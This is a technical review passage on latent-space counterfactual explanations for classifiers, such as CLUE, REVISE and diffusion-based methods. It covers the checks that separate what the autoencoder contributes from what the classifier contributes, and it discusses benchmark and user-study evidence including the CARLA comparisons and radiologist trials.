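They describe LAPACE as perfectly robust to small changes in the input, but this applies only to the centres. Everyone refused a loan receives the same five centres, so these answers are stable because they don't depend on the applicant. The first valid point on each path depends on the applicant and isn't guaranteed to be stable.

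The VAE was less accurate on tables with many categorical features. Jiang and colleagues trained new classifiers to imitate the original classifier's predictions, using either real records or records generated by the VAE. When the original classifier was a neural network for census data, the new classifiers agreed with it on 89% of test records after training on real records, but on only 76% after training on generated ones. On a credit table with only continuous features, the figures were 92% and 90%.

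### Adding class densities to a gradient search

A class's codes need not form Gaussian clusters. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained autoencoder unchanged and fits a normalizing flow to its codes. The flow estimates how probable a code is within each class. The paper's method, PLACE, adds $-\log p(z'\mid\tilde y)$ to the objective of a gradient search, so the search favours codes typical of the target class.

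On MNIST, PLACE had a higher average log density than REVISE (−120.7 compared with −135.7) but made larger changes. On celebrity faces, REVISE had the higher log density (−1,909 compared with −1,951), but its images were far worse, with an FID of 443 compared with 124 for PLACE. A code can therefore have a high estimated density and still decode to an unrealistic image.

### Classes from the classifier or from the labels

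These methods differ in whose classes they use to arrange the latent space.

| Method | Which classifier it explains | Class information used in training |
|---|---|---|
| DiVE | an existing one | none |
| Interpolated output for regression | an existing one | the model's predictions |
| Gaussian mixture with one centre per class | an existing one | the classifier's predictions |
| GdVAE | its own | true labels |
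| LAPACE | an existing one | the classifier's predictions |
| PLACE | an existing one | not specified |

True labels are appropriate for GdVAE, because its classifier consists of the class distributions that it learns from them. They can mislead when the goal is to explain an existing classifier. The neural network that Jiang and colleagues explained on census data was 82% accurate, so its predictions differed from the labels for 18% of the test records. Clustering by label would group those records with a class the network didn't predict, although a classifier's mistakes are often what a user most wants explained. Jiang and colleagues' illustrations with MNIST digits come from a model trained on the true labels, so they show how the VAE turns a 5 into a 7, but not how any classifier responds.

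Using predictions fixes this problem, but the centre of a class still reflects everything its members have in common, including features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a bank's classifier uses only income, and approved applicants also tend to be older. The centre of the approved class will then have both a higher income and a higher age, and a straight path to it will usually raise both. The classifier will approve the new record, but the explanation will make age wrongly appear to matter.

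## Checking whether the explanation describes the classifier or the autoencoder

A counterfactual from a latent search differs from the original input for two reasons: the search moved the code, and the autoencoder lost some detail when it encoded and decoded the input. Only the movement of the code depends on the classifier. If $x$ is the input, $\hat x=g(z_0)$ its plain reconstruction and $x'$ the counterfactual, then

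$$x'-x=(x'-\hat x)+(\hat x-x)$$

A display of $x'-x$, such as CLUE's, combines the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the change made in latent space, so a reader can easily mistake that error for features that matter to the classifier.

### Comparing the input with its plain reconstruction

The simplest check comes before any search. Encode the input, decode the unchanged code, and run the classifier on both the input and the reconstruction. The fall in entropy then splits in the same way as the image:

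$$H(x)-H(x')=\big[H(x)-H(\hat x)\big]+\big[H(\hat x)-H(x')\big]$$

Suppose the classifier's entropy is 0.9 for a scrawled digit, 0.5 for its reconstruction and 0.1 for the counterfactual. Half of the total drop of 0.8 comes from reconstruction, before the search begins. The search explains only the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the difference between the counterfactual and the reconstruction shows what it changed in the image.

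The other half is still useful. Losing some detail lowered the entropy by 0.4, so the classifier must respond to something in that detail. A user can look for it in the difference between the original and the reconstruction, although blur elsewhere in the image may hide it.

Comparing all the class probabilities is safer than comparing only the entropy, because a prediction split evenly between 4 and 9 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 3 and 5. Even if the probabilities are identical, the autoencoder may have dropped something the classifier uses. For example, an X-ray classifier might use both a shadow in the lung and a scanner mark, either of which is enough for a confident prediction. The autoencoder can then drop the mark without changing the output, and the explanation will include only the shadow.

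### How capacity affects the explanation

Antorán and colleagues varied the size of CLUE's VAE on all five datasets. With small VAEs, reconstructing an MNIST digit was enough to remove much of the classifier's uncertainty about it. This is a serious problem for CLUE. Inputs that make a classifier uncertain tend to be unusual, and a small VAE replaces unusual strokes with common ones, so it removes the features that CLUE's search is supposed to explain.

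Some of the resulting counterfactuals left the input unchanged. Others changed it a great deal while barely reducing the uncertainty, and mostly highlighted the places where the VAE reconstructed badly. With larger VAEs, the reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty and the changes became smaller. On MNIST, the entropy of the final counterfactuals stayed about the same regardless of VAE size, so a user who looks only at the final entropy won't notice if the VAE is too small.

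Datasets with more features also needed more latent coordinates. Training a larger VAE doesn't require more labels, so Antorán and colleagues suggest adding unlabelled data when the classifier's training set is small.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues varied the number of convolutional filters per layer in the VAE that explained their clothing classifier. The encoder and decoder together had about 12,000 weights with 8 filters per layer and about 324,000 with 64. The 8-filter VAE could not both fit the data well and reach high mutual information. Its causal factor still changed the classifier's output and its other factors still did not, but the images only weakly resembled real clothes. With 64 filters, the factors separated just as clearly and the images looked like the training data.

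So a clean separation between factors does not show that the VAE is large enough. The 5% certificate does not show this either, because it covers only inputs that the decoder produces.

### Realistic inputs and what the classifier has learned

A more basic objection would apply even if the VAE reconstructed every input perfectly. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that using a VAE shifts the task of learning what realistic data look like from the classifier to the VAE. The counterfactual may then look convincing because the VAE has learned the data well, even if the classifier has not.

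One experiment used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7 for a simple MNIST classifier with an accuracy above 90%. The direct search over pixels returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, while REVISE returned a fairly convincing 7. The classifier gave all three results a high probability of being a 7, so its output can't show which image best represents what it has learned about 7s.

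To measure this, they generate inputs from the classifier alone. Starting from random values, a program repeatedly raises the classifier's score for the target class and adds a little noise:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal{E}(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon r_j$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$, the energy, is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class $y'$, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $r_j$ is random noise. (The printed formula omits the gradient sign.) The experiments on real datasets used 500 steps and generated ten samples for each counterfactual. Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class.

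Their own method, ECCCo, needs no VAE. It searches over the inputs directly and minimises the classification loss, the distance from the original, the energy, and a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. The uncertainty measure comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to work out which labels could reasonably apply to an input.

They tested the methods on eight datasets. These are the results for a tabular dataset of Californian housing, where lower is better in both columns. The joint energy models are classifiers that also learn to generate realistic inputs.

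| Classifier | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | direct | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | direct | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The implausibility column supports the objection best. REVISE scores 0.58 for one set of classifiers and 0.59 for the other, although only the second set learned to generate realistic data. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a classifier from how realistic REVISE's counterfactuals look. ECCCo's score falls from 1.94 for the first set to 0.69 for the second, so its counterfactuals do reflect the difference.

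The unfaithfulness scores are weaker evidence against REVISE. It does slightly better than the direct search for the ordinary networks and clearly better for the joint energy models, where it matches ECCCo. It should do worse than the direct search if a VAE made explanations less faithful. On a credit dataset with ordinary networks, REVISE scored 4.09, the direct search 4.10 and ECCCo 3.84. On MNIST the scores were nearly equal, at 0.248 for REVISE, 0.247 for the direct search and 0.243 for ECCCo with the simple network.

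The measure is also biased towards ECCCo, which lowers the same energy used to generate the comparison samples. It can also depend on arbitrary settings, such as the number of sampling steps. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the samples keep drifting in one direction and their distance from any counterfactual depends on how many steps are run.

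Altmeyer and colleagues also define faithfulness as agreement with what the classifier has learned about the data. An adversarial change to a few pixels scores poorly on this measure, even though it changes the classifier's output. Users who want to know which changes affect the output need a different test from users who want to know what the classifier has learned a 7 looks like.

Newer work still raises the concern about a separate generator. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an external encoder may not be aligned with the classifier and can bias the explanation. It also cites a call to put faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

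### What a search among realistic inputs cannot find

A latent search can't reveal that a classifier relies on patterns the decoder never produces. This is because the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code is $J_g(z)^\top\nabla f$, and any part of $\nabla f$ perpendicular to every direction in which the decoder can change the input contributes nothing to it.

Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same value, and the decoder has learned this, so $g(z)=(z,z)$. Three classifiers use the scores

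$$2x_1,\qquad x_1+x_2,\qquad 100x_1-98x_2$$

All three scores equal $2z$ for every decoded record, so the same latent search returns the same explanation for all three classifiers. But increasing the first column alone by 0.01 raises the scores by 0.02, 0.01 and 1. The third classifier is extremely sensitive to a mismatch between the columns, and no search through this decoder will reveal this sensitivity.

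Altmeyer and colleagues may have seen a small case of this when they restricted ECCCo to the main directions of variation in the data. For the simple MNIST network, unfaithfulness rose from 0.243 to 0.246. They suggest that networks vulnerable to adversarial examples may be particularly sensitive to the variation this restriction removes.

CLUE has a related problem with inputs outside the training distribution. Antorán and colleagues note that it returns the nearest realistic equivalent of such an input. If a smear on the page made the classifier uncertain, the VAE may delete the smear when it first reconstructs the input. Comparing the classifier's entropy on the input and on the reconstruction would reveal this, because the entropy would fall before the search starts.

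One reply is that users only want realistic changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that an explanation means something only if it describes combinations that occur in the data. No one who was refused a loan wants to hear that a negative number of late payments would have helped, and a doctor would be unhappy to learn that a diagnostic system depends on a biologically implausible attribute.

The loan example is convincing because an applicant can only submit a real application, so the classifier's behaviour on impossible ones doesn't matter to them. The same goes for anyone who wants to know how a classifier separates ordinary 4s from ordinary 9s.

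If the system does depend on an implausible attribute, however, the doctor has good reason to distrust it, and an explanation that hides this dependence is harmful. Off-manifold behaviour also matters to anyone who has to defend a classifier against deliberate manipulation, move it to a hospital with different scanners, or certify that it ignores some feature. These users also need to search the inputs directly.

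### Replacing the classifier and keeping the autoencoder

Another way to find out what an explanation describes is to change the classifier and see whether the explanation changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed such a test for maps of important pixels. For a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights, so new weights must give a new explanation. The test applies the same reasoning to deep networks. It randomises all the weights, either at once or layer by layer, or only those in a single layer, and compares the maps before and after.

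For a latent search, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose a set of inputs and record their counterfactuals for the original classifier.
2. Replace the classifier, keeping the same autoencoder, starting codes, random seeds and search settings.
3. Repeat the search and measure how much the counterfactuals differ from the first set.
4. Repeat the search with the original classifier and new random seeds, to see how much the results vary anyway.

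If replacing the classifier changes the results no more than changing the seed does, the explanation probably describes the autoencoder. But the two classifiers might also agree on realistic data, as the three scores above do, so it is best to use a replacement known to behave differently on real inputs. Joshi and colleagues did this in 2018 with their two hair-colour networks, whose explanations differed even though the VAE was the same.

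A network with random weights is easier to obtain but often less useful. Its output may hardly vary with the input, leaving the search with almost no gradient to follow, so it returns little more than the plain reconstruction. This can still help, because any visible differences between the reconstruction and the input come from the autoencoder.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used the same generator of ImageNet photographs with seven classifiers, including an AlexNet with random weights. In their standard setting, they started from 300 photographs and aimed for a similar class, such as leopard for a cheetah. The classifier assigned the result to the target class in 99% of cases for the trained AlexNet, 95% for a large ConvNeXt, 84% for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and 0% for the random network.

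The zero shows that the generator could not satisfy every classifier. It doesn't show that the images for the trained classifiers differ in ways that match how those classifiers work. Showing this would require comparing the images for the same photograph across classifiers.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes two ways the original test can mislead. First, an explanation that contains random noise changes on every run, so it can pass without reflecting the network at all. Step 4 above guards against this. Second, when only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still pass on much of the same information. A good explanation should then stay partly the same, but the test will wrongly give it a lower score.

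Some methods don't allow the classifier to be replaced while keeping the same VAE. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train the VAE together with the classifier's output, and LAPACE trains its VAE on the classifier's predictions. Both methods need a new VAE for each new classifier, so the fair comparison is with several VAEs trained for the original classifier from different seeds.

### Stronger generators

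If the autoencoder loses too much detail, one remedy is a better generator. This reduces reconstruction error, but it creates problems of its own.

Hierarchical VAEs divide the code into layers. The top layer holds the coarse content of an image, and each lower layer adds detail. In *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, Vercheval and Pižurica (2021) trained such a model, VAEX, on celebrity faces and the probabilities that a sex classifier gave for each face. To make a counterfactual, they encoded a face, switched the probabilities and decoded.

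At first, only 13.9% of the results got the new label. The decoder predicts each lower layer from the layers above it, and the encoder then corrects the prediction to match the original photograph. These corrections undid the change, so Vercheval and Pižurica weakened them by a factor $r$. With $r=0.6$, 96.1% of the results got the new label, and with $r=0$, all of them did.

Lowering $r$ also throws away detail. At $r=0$ only the top layer of the original code remains, and the FID rose from 48.1 for plain reconstructions to 66.0 for counterfactuals. Comparing each counterfactual with a reconstruction made with the same $r$ and the original probabilities keeps the lost detail from looking like part of the explanation.

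Some of the female counterfactuals show more of a smile, which Vercheval and Pižurica attribute to a bias in the classifier. But VAEX does not use the classifier while generating an image. It has only learned which faces go with which probabilities, so the smiles may come from the training photographs rather than the classifier. Changing only the smile and running the classifier again would show whether smiling affects its output.

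**Normalizing flows** have an exact inverse, so they have no reconstruction error apart from rounding. Altmeyer and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel that searches a flow's latent space. However, a flow's code has as many coordinates as the input, so the search can in principle reach any image, including an adversarial example. The flow that Pegios and colleagues tested also let the search pass straight through a gap in the data.

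**Diffusion models** generate images by removing noise in many small steps. According to Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, they have become the standard choice because VAEs tend to give blurry images. The usual method adds noise to the original, often up to the halfway point, and then removes it while steering toward the target class. At each step the classifier's gradient shifts the mean of the next image:

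$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y'\mid x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the model's mean and variance for the next step, and $s$ sets the steering strength. An ordinary classifier was not trained on such noisy images, so many methods first estimate the clean image and run the classifier on that. This takes a lot of computation. DiME, an early method, needs about 1,800 steps for each counterfactual.

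*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) made the approach work for arbitrary ImageNet classifiers by adding a second classifier that resists adversarial examples. As Väth and colleagues explain, the method takes this robust classifier's gradient and moves it to within 30° of the gradient of the classifier being explained. At the edge of that range, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 in a perpendicular direction that comes from the robust classifier. The change along the explained classifier's gradient may be faint speckle, so much of what a person sees could come from the robust classifier. Repeating the test with a different robust classifier and the same explained classifier would show how much does.

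Newer methods try to avoid this dependence. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses no robust classifier. It finds the important region of the image with a visual explanation, prunes the gradient of the classifier being explained, and generates the result with a latent diffusion model. The pruning may remove patterns that the classifier relies on. Oueslati and colleagues build a classifier into the diffusion model, along with concepts that a user can switch on and off. On celebrity faces, their method changed the prediction at least as often as methods with a separate classifier and stayed visually closer to the original. But like GdVAE, it explains its own classifier rather than an existing one.

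Latent diffusion models also bring back the original problem because they add and remove noise in an autoencoder's latent space. Zeng and colleagues found in 2026 that this can alter regions that should stay fixed.

Zaher and colleagues found with StyleGAN that better image quality doesn't remove the risk of adversarial examples either. A generator that can reproduce finer detail can also reproduce more of the faint patterns that fool a classifier.

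For a diffusion model, the equivalent of a plain reconstruction is to add the same amount of noise as for the explanation and remove it without steering. The result is partly random, so a user should repeat this with several seeds and run the classifier on each image. With a latent diffusion model, it also helps to encode and decode the original without adding noise, which separates the autoencoder's errors from the changes the diffusion steps make.

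## Testing explanations on synthetic data, on benchmarks and with people

Swapping the classifier shows whether an explanation depends on it, but not whether the explanation is right. The true ambiguity of a real input is unknown, so nobody can check whether a counterfactual removed it or only made the classifier more confident. "Getting a CLUE" therefore tests explanations on generated data, where the true ambiguity is known.

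### A source of data with known uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues use one generative model as the source of all the data in the test. It is a VAE with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), which can fill in any missing entries of a record from the entries it receives. They train it on inputs and labels together, so it also gives the true probability of each label for any input. The test has four steps:

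1. Train the source on a real dataset.
2. Draw artificial inputs and labels from it, and use them to train a Bayesian network and CLUE's own VAE.
3. Draw more artificial inputs, keep those that the network is uncertain about, and generate a counterfactual for each.
4. Use the source to compute the true label probabilities for each counterfactual, and how likely the counterfactual is as a piece of data.

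For aleatoric uncertainty, the score is the fall in true entropy from the original $x_0$ to the counterfactual $x_c$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}_{gt}=\mathcal{H}_{gt}(y\mid x_0)-\mathcal{H}_{gt}(y\mid x_c)$$

Suppose an artificial digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, which gives an entropy of 0.69. Adding well-placed speckle might lower the network's entropy to 0.05, but the two digits would still be equally likely under the source that generated the data, so the score would be zero. Redrawing the ambiguous stroke lowers both the network's entropy and the source's.

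Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network rather than the data, so the source has no true value for it. The test instead measures how much the network's error falls, taking the source's most probable label as correct, so becoming confident in the wrong label does not count as an improvement.

### Results against two simpler methods

The first rival, local sensitivity, takes a single step against the gradient of the uncertainty, $x_c=x_0-\eta\nabla_x\mathcal{H}$. The second, U-FIDO, decides for each feature whether to keep it or replace it with the value that a VAEAC expects from the features it keeps. It can therefore leave a feature exactly as it was, which a decoder rarely does. (The printed objective penalises the number of features kept. Anyone who wants small changes should penalise the number replaced.)

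Each method has a setting that trades the size of the change to the input against the uncertainty removed. Antorán and colleagues try many values of this setting and score each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) at its best value. A method that returned the input unchanged would score 0.71, because it would have the smallest possible distance but remove no uncertainty. In a second comparison, they replace the size of the change with the fall in the input's likelihood under the source.

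| Dataset and uncertainty | Size: sensitivity | Size: CLUE | Size: U-FIDO | Likelihood: sensitivity | Likelihood: CLUE | Likelihood: U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0 |
| LSAT, aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0 |
| COMPAS, epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS, aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
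| Wine, epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Wine, aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Credit, epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Credit, aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

CLUE wins four of the ten tasks on size of change, ties one and loses five. The paper reports in its text that CLUE performs best on likelihood in eight of the ten tasks, but its table shows six wins, one three-way tie and three losses to U-FIDO, which is at most seven wins if the tie counts as one.

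All three methods score 0.71 for epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, which is no better than returning the input unchanged.

CLUE does best on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and worst on LSAT, which has four features. Antorán and colleagues suggest that U-FIDO's mask works well with few features but becomes noisy with many, while searching in latent space works better on complex data. For a table with only a few columns, U-FIDO is worth trying first. Scores can be compared only within a row, because each dataset is scaled differently. A method that scores 0 matched the best values seen on that dataset, but may still leave some uncertainty.

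### Whether a VAE source favours VAE methods

The artificial data come from a VAE's decoder, so they should be easy for another VAE to learn, especially since CLUE's VAE has nearly the same network design as the source. The data also can't contain the odd marks that a VAE tends to lose. Antorán and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using a two-stage VAE as the source.

They also offer three arguments against the objection. First, a VAE is flexible enough to leave other VAEs little to exploit. Second, the true uncertainty depends on how the source assigns labels, which CLUE's VAE does not model. Third, U-FIDO also uses a generative model, so it should benefit equally. The third argument is reasonable for the comparison between CLUE and U-FIDO, but it does not apply to local sensitivity, which uses no generative model.

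They also repeated the comparison on real data, replacing the true uncertainty with the network's own and the likelihood with the distance to the nearest training example.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO | Distance to training data: sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 7.98 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
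| Wine | 0.481 | 1.409 | 1.307 | 3.32 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Credit | 0.224 | 0.147 | 0.017 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.86 |
| MNIST | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.409 | 6.90 | 4.37 | 4.89 |

CLUE does no worse against U-FIDO on real data than on synthetic data, so the synthetic source does not appear to have favoured it. On LSAT, CLUE clearly lost to U-FIDO in the synthetic test but does slightly better than U-FIDO on real data.

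The comparison with local sensitivity is less favorable to CLUE. On Credit, local sensitivity, which takes a single gradient step, removed more uncertainty than CLUE and ended closer to real records. Antorán and colleagues still rank CLUE first on Credit because they average each record's ratio of uncertainty removed to distance, which gives 0.29 for CLUE and 0.12 for sensitivity. Dividing the average uncertainty removed by the average distance reverses the order, giving 0.14 for CLUE and 0.29 for sensitivity. A few records with very small distances could explain the difference.

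The real-data check also lacks the main advantage of the synthetic test. It relies on the network's own uncertainty, which an adversarial change lowers just as a genuine repair does. Only the distance column helps tell the two apart.

### Predicting when the classifier will be certain

A good explanation should help a person predict how the classifier will behave on new records. In 2021 Antorán and colleagues tested this with machine-learning graduate students, as stand-ins for practitioners. Each question showed one record for which the network's prediction was uncertain and a similar one for which it was certain. The student then judged whether the prediction for a third record would be certain. Ten students took each version of the survey and answered 18 questions, half on the LSAT dataset and half on COMPAS.

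The four versions differed only in the source of the certain record: CLUE, local sensitivity, a random draw from the test set, or a person who had matched real certain records to the uncertain ones. To keep their own preferences out of the survey, the researchers had another participant choose the third records and pair each with a similar uncertain record.

| Source of the certain record | All questions | Third record certain | Third record uncertain |
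|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from records that the network was certain about. Judging by the percentages, there were ten of these and eight that it was uncertain about. With CLUE, students gave on average 3.6 more correct answers each than with the human-chosen examples, and 3.3 of those were on records the network was certain about.

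In the other three groups, students did worse than chance on records the classifier was certain about, probably because of how the records were paired. The third record in each set resembled the uncertain example beside it, so "uncertain" was the natural answer unless the certain example gave a reason to reject it. CLUE's examples often did, perhaps because they differed from the uncertain record in the features that mattered. The study shows that CLUE can help people avoid being misled by a resemblance, but its advantage might be smaller with records chosen at random.

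The p-values are about 0.00002 or less for each comparison. Antorán and colleagues caution that their test assumes the answers are independent, which they may not be, but consider the p-values low enough to be safe. Treating the 180 answers in each group as independent gives almost exactly the published p-values. But each group's answers came from only ten people, all facing the same 18 questions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate, though a gap of 20 percentage points is still large.

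The certain COMPAS counterfactuals in the survey were also probably not typical. A record counts as certain only if its entropy is below 0.2, and CLUE lowered the entropy of real COMPAS records by only 0.014 on average, so most of its COMPAS counterfactuals probably stay above that threshold.

A smaller study planted a known weakness in a classifier of 4s, 7s and 9s. The researchers picked 40 training 7s with a dash through the stem, found the 12 most similar 7s to each, and deleted all 520. They did the same for 4s with a closed top. The classifier then became uncertain about such digits. Five students who saw only labelled examples predicted its uncertainty correctly 67% of the time, and five who also saw CLUE's counterfactuals predicted it correctly 88% of the time. The first group saw no counterfactuals, so the gain might not be specific to CLUE.

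### CARLA

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the methods to compare it with and the measures to use. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) provided a common software library and used it to compare 11 methods, including REVISE and CLUE but not C-CHVAE.

Benchmarks of this kind measure several properties:

- Validity is how often the counterfactual gets the desired output. CARLA calls it the success rate.
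- Proximity is how little the input changes, either in the number of features or in their total change.
- Plausibility, in CARLA, is the share of the five nearest records that the classifier puts in the same class as the counterfactual.
- Runtime is the average number of seconds per explanation.

CARLA also counts unnecessary changes. A change is unnecessary if undoing it alone keeps the new output. Its last measure counts changes to features that should stay fixed. These are the results for a neural network on the Adult census data.

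| Method | Success | Neighbours in same class | Unnecessary changes | Forbidden changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient search | 50% | 0.23 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 15.7 |
| DICE | 100% | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 0.30 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| FACE | 100% | 0.60 | 5.1 | 1.41 | 4.3 |
| CLUE | 100% | 0.82 | 8.1 | 1.28 | 2.7 |
| REVISE | 100% | 0.20 | 8.7 | 1.33 | 8.3 |

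DICE searches the input space directly for a varied set of counterfactuals. Growing Spheres samples random points in increasingly wide shells around the original input. FACE returns real records that are connected to the original by a chain of similar records.

The latent searches make by far the most unnecessary changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues think the likely cause is imprecise reconstruction, which changes every feature slightly. This also fits the proximity results, where CLUE and REVISE had the smallest total change but altered the most features among the methods that take relations between features into account. A person reading such advice would need something like CLUE's display rules to filter out the small changes.

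The ranking of methods by plausibility can change with the classifier. CLUE scored 0.82 and REVISE 0.20 with the neural network, but with logistic regression on the same data CLUE scored 0.33 and REVISE 0.62. On a credit dataset both scored 1.00 with both classifiers, but 93% of its records belong to the favourable class, so almost any counterfactual would have favourable neighbours.

CLUE took about two to three seconds per record and REVISE took four to eight. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the methods with a generative model as the fastest in their group, because one trained VAE can be used for many records. These methods were the fastest on the credit data, where FACE took 16 to 20 seconds, but REVISE was the slowest in the group on the Adult data.

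### Nine datasets in 2025

Many later scores for REVISE come from papers that propose a competing method, such as those on ECCCo and PCG. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also proposes its own method, but its test of CLUE is broad. It uses CARLA's implementation and covers nine tabular datasets, with continuous features only, and three ways of training an ensemble of 20 networks.

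CLUE produced scores on only one of the nine datasets with each type of ensemble, because it failed to find counterfactuals on the others, even though the researchers had tried 50 settings. The cause is unclear, since CLUE had a success rate of at least 93% on Adult and the credit data in 2021 with the same library. It makes sense to check this implementation's success rate on one's own data before looking at any other score.

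CLUE worked with the first ensemble on only one dataset, COMPAS. Here invalidity is one minus the probability of the target class, and implausibility is the distance to the nearest training record. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Invalidity | Distance from original | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.34 | 22.2 | 10.2 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.60 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
| DICE | 0.39 | 29.1 | 2.4 |
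| FACE | 0.43 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.01 | 20.7 | 9.4 |
| Uncertainty and distance | 0.45 | 12.5 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show the paper's own method, first without and then with a penalty on distance. CLUE's results were the furthest from real records, although it uses a VAE to keep them close. FACE gets the best possible implausibility score, 0, because it returns training records, so this score doesn't measure how good the method is.

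With the second ensemble, CLUE worked on only one dataset, about customers who leave a company. Its answers were almost 3,900 units from the originals, compared with 3 to 14 for the paper's own methods. Similar customers got identical answers. This would count as a success on a benchmark that measured only stability, but it suggests that CLUE was sending them all to the same remote point.

More generally, the paper warns that a method can search with a poor distance measure and still score well on a benchmark that uses the same measure. Evaluating with a second distance measure, chosen for the application, would help expose this.

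### Radiologists and false alarms

Medicine offers a harder test, because a doctor needs to know when a prediction is wrong. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explained chest X-ray classifiers with a plain autoencoder rather than a VAE. Their method computes the classifier's gradient once, at the code $z$ of the X-ray, and moves along it:

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(g(z))}{\partial z}$$

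Decoding $z_\lambda$ for a range of $\lambda$ values gives a short video in which the feature behind the prediction fades or grows. The range is chosen so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 X-rays. The classifier had predicted one of six conditions in each, and half of these predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three standard heat maps and once with the video and its own heat map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

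For correct predictions, the video raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). For false positives, confidence should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 0.57). So the video made the radiologists slightly more confident when the classifier was right, but did not help them notice when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues worry that readers may be overconfident in the model, though they add that some labels may have been incorrect. The radiologists never rated predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either display was better than none.

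*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the same ratings by condition. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points on correct predictions and fell by 0.15 on false positives. In some of the false positives, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, so the radiologist could see the mistake. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the changes were +0.23 and −0.03. These were the two best results out of six, and each was based on 20 false positives, so a new study is needed to confirm them.

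The radiologists found the videos more intuitive than the heat maps. One also concluded that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because the patient had a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. A hospital could act on such a finding, even if the explanations do not improve the reading of individual X-rays. However, the same radiologist said that both kinds of explanation worked poorly for this condition, so the finding may not be due to the video.

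The autoencoder may cause part of the problem. Passing X-rays through it without changing their latent codes lowered the classifier's predictions by an average of 0.12 for patients with the condition and 0.04 for those without. For one classifier, the average prediction for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The explanation cannot show details that the autoencoder loses, as with CLUE's small VAEs.

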